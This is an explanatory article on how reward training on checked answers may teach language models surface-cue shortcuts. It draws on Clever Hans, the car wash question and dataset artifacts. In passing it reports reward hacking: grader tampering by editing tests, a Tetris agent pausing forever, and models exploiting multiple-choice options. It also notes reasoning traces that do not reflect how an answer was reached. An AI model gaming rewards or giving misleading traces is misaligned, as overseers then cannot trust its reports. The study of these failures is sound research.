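# How training on rewarded answers can teach shortcuts that look like reasoning

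## Training models on questions with known answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions with known answers. The model writes a response, a program compares the final answer with an answer key, and training makes responses with matching answers more likely. RLVR is now a common last stage in building models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Some researchers suspect that it can teach a model to earn the reward by relying on surface features of a question, while still producing text that looks like reasoning about the question's content.

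A language model is a program that continues text. It receives a prompt, the text a user or another program sends it, and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Because the pick involves chance, one prompt can lead to many different responses, and RLVR depends on this variation. The model computes the probabilities using billions of numbers called parameters, which are adjusted during training.

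Training begins with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and each adjustment makes the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building a family of open models. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Together with two shorter stages on selected text, it took about 47 of the 56 days needed to build the larger reasoning model.

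A pretrained model continues text, so it doesn't reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning on worked examples fixes much of this problem. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of questions with good responses, which it learns to imitate. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has about 2.3 million examples, and other language models wrote many of the responses.

In examples meant to teach reasoning, the response consists of a trace and a final answer. The trace, which many papers call a chain of thought, is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. It helps the model reach correct answers. When Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned a model to answer school arithmetic problems without intermediate steps, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Each token of a trace becomes part of the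 text from which the model computes the next one, so the model can build on a half-finished calculation.

### Rewarding the answer

Good traces are expensive when people write them. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) collected 110,000 examples of a task in which a model decides whether two figures in a company's annual report refer to the same fact. Eight professional annotators wrote the reasoning for 10,000 of these, and two financial experts checked the results. The other 100,000 have only a question and an answer. Fine-tuning on traces needs the reasoning too, whereas RLVR can use the questions and answers alone.

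In reinforcement learning, or reward training, a model produces responses, each response gets a score, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for one form of this training. An established form of reward training for language models used scores from a second model trained to predict human preferences. Tulu 3 replaced that model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and none otherwise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes not needing human feedback as the method's main improvement.

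The verifier is the program or model that determines whether a response earns the reward. For mathematics, Olmo 3's verifier cleans up the final answer, uses algebra software to test whether it equals the reference answer, and returns 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of test cases. For general chat, a second language model scores the response between 0 and 1, so the reward is "verifiable" only in a loose sense.

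A verifier for mathematics has to find the final answer before it can check it. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model puts its reasoning between two tags and its answer in a box, and the verifier compares only the contents of the box with the answer key. The score is therefore an outcome reward, one that depends only on the final answer. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek explain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that they chose an outcome reward and placed no constraints on the reasoning because human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They also decided against using neural networks to grade the reasoning because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large training runs.

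### One problem through a training step

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school arithmetic problems, 7,500 of them for training. In one training problem, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find the total, which the answer key lists as 72.

A training step starts with the model answering each question several times. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, but the example below uses only five responses to one question. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), a paper on efficient ways to evaluate language models, gives one right solution and three wrong ones to the Natalia problem. The first four responses follow those solutions, and the fifth is made up.

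| What the trace does | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Halves 48 to get 24, adds 48 and 24 | 72 | 1 |
| Halves 48 to get 24, then adds 20 by mistake | 68 | 0 |
| Halves 48 to get 24, then adds 22 by mistake | 70 | 0 |
| Doubles 48 to get 96, adds 48 and 96 | 144 | 0 |
| Swaps the months: 24 clips in April, 48 in May | 72 | 1 |

The verifier compares each total with 72 and rewards the two responses that match. The update then adjusts the parameters to make those two responses more likely and the other three less likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the general procedure similarly, and training repeats it over thousands of questions. If all five responses had earned the same reward, there would be no basis for making one more likely than another, and Ettinger and colleagues drop such groups from training.

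The reward applies to the whole response, so training makes the correct halving less likely along with the slip that follows it in the response that ends in 68. It also makes the misreading more likely along with the correct sum in the response that swaps the months. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) labelled sampled solutions only by their final answers, and noted that some reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the RLVR objective as reinforcing any trace that yields a correct answer.

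One lucky misreading does little harm. A model that habitually swapped months would lose rewards on all the problems where the order matters, so over a long run training should favor the sound method. This is a good reason to expect reward training to teach real skills, since a bad habit survives only if it earns rewards regularly.

The Natalia problem gives the number of friends who bought clips in April but not the number of clips, so the answer 72 assumes one clip per friend. A careful reader might ask how many each friend bought, but a response that stopped to ask would score 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limitation of RLVR, whose reward gives a model an incentive to guess when it is uncertain.

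The questions used in training differ from the ones people ask later. The training distribution is the set of questions, with their answer keys, on which the model earns rewards, and RLVR maximises the average reward over that set only. A deployment prompt is what a real user or program sends to the finished model, and it may leave out a necessary fact or allow several good answers. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A clinician would consider both and order tests, while a model trained to give one answer per question tends to commit to one diagnosis.

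### The argument in five premises

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that rewarding outcomes gives models no guidance about the reasoning process, so they can learn to exploit memorised patterns and surface cues. A cue is a surface feature of a question, such as a phrase, a format or a familiar opening, that predicts the rewarded answer without determining it. The word "altogether" in the Natalia problem, for example, is a cue for addition.

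1. The reward depends on the final answer, not on the method that produced it.
2. On many training questions, a cue predicts the rewarded answer.
3. Training can therefore strengthen the use of that cue.
4. The trace can look like reasoning all the same.
5. Deployment prompts break the link between cue and answer, so a model that relies on the cue fails on them.

Premise 1 defines an outcome reward. Training runs can add other rewards, so how well the premise describes a given model's training is an empirical question. DeepSeek, for example, also rewarded using the tags and, in its later model, keeping the trace in one language. Neither reward depends on whether the steps are valid.

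Premise 2, that cues predict answers on many training questions, is an empirical claim that can be true of one question set and false of another. Cobbe and colleagues tried to avoid problems that share a template or differ only in superficial details, a fault they found in many other datasets. This suggests that the problem is real and that people who write question sets can reduce it.

Premise 3 follows partly from the method. If responses that rely on a cue earn more reward than the alternatives, the update will favour them. But the sound method also earns rewards, usually more reliably, and experiments are needed to show which of the two gains more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring why some traits of a model become more common during reward training, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. Not every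 learned pattern is a fault. Pang and colleagues point to tasks, such as sorting bank transactions into 62 categories, where the same procedure is right every time and the model is meant to learn it.

Because the reward doesn't depend on the trace, a trace can look like reasoning without supporting the answer (premise 4). How often this happens has to be measured. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined leading models' correct answers to hard science problems for solutions that skipped the step the problem was meant to test, for example by guessing or trying out numbers. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers did so. The automatic judge used for these figures missed about two fifths of the cases that human experts had flagged, so the true shares are probably higher.

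These results need careful interpretation because a wrong method does not always rely on a surface cue. In one of Ren and colleagues' cases, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated the size of the primes and tried nearby candidates until a product matched. It skipped the number theory, but its answer depended entirely on the number in the question. The study also examined finished models, so it cannot show that reward training caused the habit. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, counting a trace as shortcut reasoning only if the answer passes when a hint or loophole is present and fails once the researchers remove it.

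Premise 5 combines a claim that is almost true by definition with an empirical one. If a model answers from a cue that points to the wrong answer, the model will be wrong. Only evidence from use can show how often real prompts contain such cues, but they certainly can. For example, when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, the short distance suggests walking, even though they need to bring the car.

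### Two stronger claims

Training on rewarded answers can teach shortcuts, but there is good evidence that models trained this way can also reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that logically follow from each other. DeepSeek trained one model by reward alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would almost never be correct, but the score doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

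Research mathematics is a harder test because there is no answer key to match and other mathematicians can check every step of a proof. An essay in Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in one attempt. It also reports that Apple researchers found that the accuracy of such models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions. Both findings can be true, because a model may work through one question soundly and answer the next from a cue. They don't establish how often each happens or on what kind of question.

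A reasoning trace that has little to do with how the model got its answer will mislead a reader, but the model need not intend to deceive. Such a trace can arise simply because the reward never tested it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a much simpler system that learned a shortcut, a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It wasn't trying to fool anyone, but as long as the coin stayed where it was, anyone watching would have thought the program was going after it.

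## Telling surface matching from genuine reading

We can find out what the program in the coin game learned by moving the coin. A program that learned to collect coins will go to its new position, while one that learned to run to the right will run past it. The same test works on a language model if we change a fact in the question instead of moving a coin.

A model is genuinely reading a question if its answer changes when the relevant content changes and stays the same when only irrelevant wording changes. It is surface matching if it chooses its answer from cues, so the answer stays the same even when the relevant content changes. Both definitions describe behaviour and imply nothing about inner experience.

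A paired test consists of two questions that differ in one relevant fact and therefore have different correct answers. If Natalia sells twice as many clips in May instead of half as many, the total rises from 72 to 144, and a model that answers 72 both times has ignored the change. A tester can also change something irrelevant, such as Natalia's name, which should leave the answer at 72. Researchers apply the same logic when they show a model only the answer choices, rename the terms in a logic rule or alter a well-known riddle.

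### The horse that seemed to add

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read and tell the time, and in 1904 a commission of 13 people concluded that there was no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the performance.

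Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap out the number on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number to the horse, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the men knew the total. His answers therefore depended on what the questioner knew, which has no bearing on what two numbers add up to.

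Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The horse answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it couldn't, so the cue had to be visible. Pfungst found it by watching von Osten, who leaned forward a little after asking a question and jerked his head up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Von Osten made both movements involuntarily, and most onlookers never noticed them.

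Finally, Pfungst produced the cue on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14, following the cue rather than the question.

Hans had a real skill, but spectators mistook it for a different one. When a signal came slightly late, Hans stopped his hoof in mid-air, which looked like he was catching his own mistake. Weak tests added to the confusion. Von Osten's blinders were so small that Hans may have seen over them, which probably explains a newspaper report that he still answered correctly while wearing them.

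### How such cases came to be called shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped Clever Hans and similar cases from several fields under the name "shortcut learning". They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Psychologists who study animals already had the term "unintended cue learning", and education researchers spoke of "surface learning" when a student passed a multiple-choice exam by rote. In one machine learning case, a program trained to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture. It predicted pneumonia fairly well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

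Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions varied, because it had learned to go by position. It could have sorted the training pictures correctly using at least three rules, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and nothing in those pictures marked shape as the right one.

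The definitions above refer to "relevant" content, but the data alone can't determine what is relevant. That depends on the task the question's writer meant to pose. Everyone usually agrees on what that task is, but a test is less reliable when they don't.

Geirhos and colleagues also adapt Morgan's Canon, a rule from animal psychology against explaining behaviour by a higher mental ability when a simpler process would do. They warn against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the high-level ability, though they add that neural networks can acquire such abilities.

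### What surface matching is not

Memorising an answer helps only with that question, whereas a cue can work on every question that contains it. The two overlap when someone slightly alters a famous question and the model gives the original answer, because the familiar wording acts as a cue. Guessing doesn't depend on the question, and asking the same question several times will often expose it because the answers vary.

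A rule of thumb such as "walk if it's close" is sound for most errands. A model that relies on it is surface matching when the question contains a fact that overrules the rule and the model gives the same answer anyway. An arithmetic slip is a different kind of error. The response to the Natalia problem that added 20 instead of 24 reached the wrong total, 68, but it used the number 48 from the question. If Natalia had sold clips to 60 friends, the same working would have given a different total.

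A model tampers with the grader when it changes how answers are scored, for example by editing the software tests it is rewarded for passing. In surface matching, the model leaves the grader alone and gives an answer that the grader correctly marks as matching the key. The common term "reward hacking" covers more than tampering. Geirhos and colleagues use it for exploiting loopholes in a reward, and mention an algorithm that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

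### The car wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that provides access to models from many developers. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Over ten tries each, 5 models chose it every time and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive", so the question is harder than it looks, at least for people who answer by pressing one of two buttons.

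Some correct answers came with strange reasons. Perplexity's Sonar model recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes emissions. In ten further runs, it gave the same argument but answered "walk" every time.

The models that failed may have had the relevant knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with a distance of 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. The follow-up question was leading, but to answer it the model still had to connect washing a car with having the car there.

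*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 1,145 requests that common sense rules out, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The requests were surrounded by numbers that suggested a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, identified the problem and declined the task in 54.8% of cases. Some models often pointed out the problem but carried out the task anyway. Models that had gone along with a request could often supply the missing common sense when asked about the underlying fact without the original task. The researchers had selected requests that made a model fail, so these rates don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use.

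Models handle most hidden requirements better than the one in the car wash question. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions, each with an unstated fact that rules out the obvious choice. Average accuracy was 84.2%, but only 61.5% on questions where some object, like the car, had to be at the destination.

### Removing the constraint

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car has to be at the car wash. It may also favour driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive, or have memorised the answer to a question that thousands of people discussed online. Li and colleagues separate the first possibility from the second by removing the constraint that rules out walking. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, they don't need the car. A model that reads the question should then answer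 "walk", while one that favours driving will still answer "drive".

Li and colleagues call their measure selectivity:

*S* = P(constraint-respecting choice when the constraint applies) − P(the same choice when it does not)

A model scores 1 if it always chooses driving when driving is necessary and never when it isn't, and 0 if its choices don't depend on the constraint, whether it always chooses driving, always chooses walking or chooses at random.

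To measure selectivity, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios in two versions each. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint, because a couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp isn't. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better choice and changing the fact reversed that choice. Ten models then answered every version seven times.

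| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

The first two columns give the share of answers that respected the constraint. For GPT-5.4, the rounded figures give 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. An ordinary benchmark includes only questions where the constraint applies, so it would report only the first column. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in that column and ranks first of the ten models, but it ranks fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually made the cautious choice in both versions.

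An ordinary benchmark, which tests only the first version, overrates a model that applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones. The model's average accuracy on the two versions is (1 + *S*)/2, and its accuracy on the first version alone is higher by half the difference between the two error rates. GPT-5.4 applied an absent constraint 30.6% of the time and missed a real one 8.4% of the time, so its ordinary score is 11.1 percentage points above its average of 80.5%. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary benchmark would overrate every one of them.

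Walking to the car wash and coming home with a dirty car is a worse mistake than wasting a little fuel by driving there for a gift card. A user might reasonably prefer a model that errs on the side of driving. But that model's correct answers are weaker evidence that it read the question, because it would have given many of them anyway.

The human raters' scores are also somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios stayed in the test. The models date from July 2026 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed a constraint of the car wash type, while GPT-5.4 met them in only 47% of its answers.

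A model used to grade the test can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of 480 answers. When they described the constraint to it, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on versions of the question where the constraint no longer applied. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly.

### Moving the car wash

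If the car has to come along, the distance doesn't matter, so a model that reads the question should favour driving whether the car wash is 10 metres or 100 kilometres away. Li and colleagues tested this on seven open models, whose public parameters let researchers compute the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance to the car wash and, for comparison, to a coffee shop, where distance should matter.

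If a model reads the question, its preference for walking, plotted against distance, should be a flat line for the car wash and a falling curve for the coffee shop. All seven models showed falling curves of similar shape for both. The curve for the car wash was lower, so the need for the car affected the answers but did not fully determine them. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

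GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving to the car wash at every distance, but mainly because it had so little preference for walking to begin with, so its accuracy doesn't show that it understood the question. For coffee 10 metres away, it favoured walking by only 2.5 to 1, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking by about 100 to 1. For a car wash at that distance, the larger model favoured driving by about 8 to 1, while the smaller one still favoured walking by about 15 to 1. Averaged over all distances, the need for the car shifted the two models' odds by similar amounts.

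The researchers measured these probabilities before the models had written any reasoning, so the curves show an initial leaning that later reasoning might overturn. Writing more did not help GPT-OSS-120B in Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason. It chose "drive" only once in ten tries.

A cue can also influence a model without determining its choice. Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheap venue that couldn't provide the service the user needed. Five of six models made the right choice at every price, though the strength of their preference changed with the price. By the definition used here, those choices count as genuine reading within the tested price range.

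Not every irrelevant detail misleads models. Adding a clause about the colour of the couch's cover, for example, changed their accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The distance affects their answers because distance usually matters in such decisions.

### Whether better prompts help

Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 17 correct answers out of 20 with a prompt that made it describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. Telling the model about the user instead, including where the car was parked, produced only 6 correct answers. Jo attributes the improvement to the model having to write down the task before choosing. In all 17 successes it described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the 3 failures it focused on getting the person there. The rest of each response built on that description.

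The effect weakened sharply in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same short prompt produced 100 correct answers out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the instructions were part of an interview-coaching product's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt encouraged the model to lead with specifics, and one response recommended walking before correctly working out that the car had to be there.

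Jo used a single question whose right answer was always to drive, so a prompt that merely made the model favour driving would have earned the same scores. Li and colleagues checked for this with three prompts on four models. Of the 12 combinations, only asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps clearly improved selectivity, by 0.041. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its accuracy when the constraint applied, but made it apply absent constraints 4.9 percentage points more often. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but hardly changed its accuracy on the ordinary questions.

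Wu and colleagues also report that prompts closed much of the gap on their impossible requests. A response earns credit only if it identifies what makes the request impossible, so refusing everything would not be enough. But every request in the benchmark contains a trap, so the scores don't measure whether the same prompts also make models find problems in reasonable requests.

These findings don't refute Jo's, because the four models didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and already respected most constraints without help. The answer format may also have made the prompts less effective. Li and colleagues required the answer on the first line, so a model that wrote no separate trace had to choose before it could list anything. DeepSeek R1 writes a trace first, which might explain why it benefited. But GPT-OSS-120B also writes one, and the same prompt appeared to make it slightly less selective.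 Nobody has yet tested Jo's prompt on pairs, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

### Is all reasoning pattern matching?

The distinction between surface matching and genuine reading might seem to disappear if reasoning is itself a kind of pattern matching. Researchers disagree about what reasoning models do. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company's model reasons as a human would, and dismissed Apple's critical results as a training quirk in obsolete models. Stephen Downes (2026), commenting on the Quanta article, suggests that the usual definition of reasoning as a chain of logical steps might be wrong, because people may have mistaken their rationalisations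 for the way they think.

The distinction doesn't depend on who is right. A system that works entirely by matching patterns could still answer both versions of the car wash question correctly if its patterns included whether the car has to be there, and that would count as genuine reading. The linguistics and AI researcher Tal Linzen takes a similarly practical view in the same article. He wants an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

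Defined this way, "genuine reading" means less than it seems to. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may fool themselves, and proposed using a label like "G0034" until they could show that the program understood anything. Likewise, passing a set of paired tests shows that a model is sensitive to the facts those pairs varied, and calling this "genuine reading" is not evidence of any further ability.

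People and animals rely on cues too. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people in Wunderlich's survey chose to walk to the car wash. Geirhos and colleagues mention rats that seemed to tell a maze's walls apart by colour but were smelling the paint. So one wrong answer about a car wash is weak evidence that a model can't reason, just as it would be for a person.

The definitions also apply to people, and paired tests can measure how much people rely on cues. The raters in Li and colleagues' study respected 96.5% of the constraints that applied and rarely acted on absent ones. In Wunderlich's survey, 71.5% of people chose "drive", but this is weaker evidence about their reliance on cues because the survey didn't ask them about the gift card. GPT-5 chose "drive" at about the same rate, in seven of ten tries, but the model and the people may have reached their answers in different ways.

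### Behaviour and internal computation

Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. When they call a model right for the wrong reason, they mean that it stops answering correctly when the constraint is removed. Two models with the same selectivity could work quite differently. One might infer from the goal that the car has to be there, while another might have stored thousands of associations between errands and vehicles. Testing more varied pairs makes the second explanation less plausible, because the stored associations should eventually run out, but no finite set of pairs can exclude it.

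These tests can't show where a habit came from either. Ordinary text contains plenty of advice to walk short distances, so pretraining alone might teach a model to recommend walking. Finding the cause requires comparing models before and after reward training.

Pfungst's first experiments had a similar limit. They showed that Hans couldn't add, but not what he was doing instead. Pfungst learned that only by finding the head movement and then making it himself. With a language model, researchers can look for internal activity that represents the constraint, alter that activity and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues suggest using their pairs for this kind of experiment.

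## Why question sets let a model succeed without reading

A model can earn rewards by surface matching only if its training questions contain cues that predict the answers in the key. Researchers look for such cues with a partial-input test, which hides part of each question and measures how often a model still answers correctly. Without the number 48, for example, nobody could work out the total in the Natalia problem. A model that still answered 72 must have got it some other way, such as by having seen the problem before.

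A score above chance shows that the visible part of the questions contains information about the answers. A model that sees the whole question may or may not use that information, and it takes further tests to find out. Most of the evidence comes from questions written to test models, because companies seldom publish the questions they use for reward training.

### Hypotheses that gave away their labels

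An influential early case is natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, online workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Using only the words and word pairs in each hypothesis, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, it scored about 53% against a baseline of about 35%.

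The cues came from the workers' habits. To write something definitely true, workers often restated the caption in vaguer terms, so a dog became an "animal" and a beach became "outdoors". SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample hypothesis for a caption about two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors." To write something possibly true, workers added a purpose or a detail the caption didn't mention, which made these sentences longer. To write something false, they used "no" or "nobody", or said the person in the caption was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

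Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that were given the premise. On SNLI, the best of them correctly answered 93.4% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% of those it had got wrong. The gap suggests that the model relied partly on the same cues, though some of the second group may simply have been harder. But 72.7% is still about twice the score expected from guessing, so the model had learned more than the workers' habits.

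These cues are hard to remove afterwards. If someone deletes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two types and become a cue for those. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem is how often each kind of example occurs, not a fault in any single example, and they suggest balancing the cues across the labels. The problem extends beyond two datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports that Poliak and colleagues (2018) beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets using hypotheses alone.

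### Reading tests that needed little reading

A reading comprehension test gives a model a passage and a question, and answering correctly should require both. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, checked this on five datasets by scrambling either the questions or the passages and training models on what was left. The table gives the share of correct answers for one part of each dataset. The models differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

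| Dataset | Whole input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI, task 2 | 100% | 17% | 86% |
| Children's Books Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| SQuAD | 70.7% | 0.6% | 10.9% |

A program generated bAbI's stories and questions from templates, using a vocabulary of only 150 words. With so little variety, the story alone can narrow down the answer, and models given only the stories scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. In the Children's Books Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the 20 sentences, presumably because the sentence around a gap often suggests the verb.

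Models did much worse without reading on the CNN news dataset. Its makers had replaced the names of people and places with anonymous labels, so a model couldn't use what it had learned about them elsewhere. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models used such knowledge to do so well on Who-did-What, which kept the names. How well cues predict answers therefore depends on how people built the question set.

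SQuAD looks best of all partly because its format keeps the question-only score low. The answer is always a stretch of the passage, so a model without the passage has almost nothing to choose from. A partial-input test also misses cues that depend on both the question and the passage, such as a sentence in the passage that shares many words with the question. As Gururangan and colleagues note, Jia and Liang had already found in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence to the passage drastically reduced the accuracy of leading SQuAD models.

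### How cues get into questions with answer keys

Reward training needs many questions with answers that a program can check, and templates are an easy way to produce them. A template keeps the wording fixed and varies the names and numbers, so the same calculation is right every time. A model can learn to do that calculation whenever it sees the wording, and its reward won't drop until someone changes the wording.

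Familiar problems also let a model succeed without reading the whole question. People who assemble question sets borrow from textbooks, competitions and public websites, and the same problems appear in pretraining text. If a set contains only the well-known version of a puzzle, a model that recognises the opening can do as well as one that reads to the end.

School arithmetic problems usually state only the numbers that the solution needs. A model can therefore use every number and take the operation from a word like "altogether". In the Natalia problem, this shortcut picks out 48, "half" and addition, but adding a half to 48 gives the wrong answer. The model has to halve 48 first and then add, and the cue doesn't indicate that order. The cue becomes less useful as problems involve more steps. A question writer could weaken it further by sometimes including an irrelevant number, such as the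 price of a clip.

Most question sets also contain only questions with exactly one answer. As with the Natalia problem, a guess may then earn the reward, while asking for a missing fact never does. FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, uses the same kind of scoring. A wrong answer and no answer both earn 0, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test.

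Adding some impossible tasks to the training set should help, but it can create a new cue. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a post on an online forum, describes a hypothetical developer who rewards a model for reporting that a file it was asked to edit doesn't exist, which the model would discover within moments. If no training task turns out to be impossible after hours of work, the model could learn that giving up is rewarded early on but never later, whatever the task is like. The post presents this as a guess, without direct evidence, but SNLI had much the same problem, because its examples were individually sound but unbalanced as a set.

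### Seeing the options first

Multiple-choice questions give a model extra clues, because it is difficult to write wrong options that look exactly like right ones. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) mentions an extreme case in which a simple decision tree scored almost 80% on the TruthfulQA benchmark without reading the questions.

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied what the models were given and when. In one condition, a model read the question and the answer options before reasoning. In another, it got only the question and had to produce its own answer. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options available. The difference was larger still for reasoning models, which are trained to write a trace before every answer.

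Some of this is luck, since a model that can't solve a four-option question will still guess it right a quarter of the time. The researchers' measure of exploitation, *E*, allows for that:

*E* = *A*ₒₚₜᵢₒₙₛ − [*A*ₒₚₑₙ + (1 − *A*ₒₚₑₙ)/*k*]

Here *A*ₒₚₜᵢₒₙₛ is the accuracy with options, *A*ₒₚₑₙ the accuracy without them and *k* the number of options. The bracket is the score a model would get by answering whatever it can solve without options and guessing the rest. Nearly every model beat that score. OpenAI's o3 got 77.3% right without options, and guessing the rest would raise that to 83.0% on four-option questions. Even a perfect score with options would give it an *E* of only 0.17, so the measure reveals little about the strongest models.

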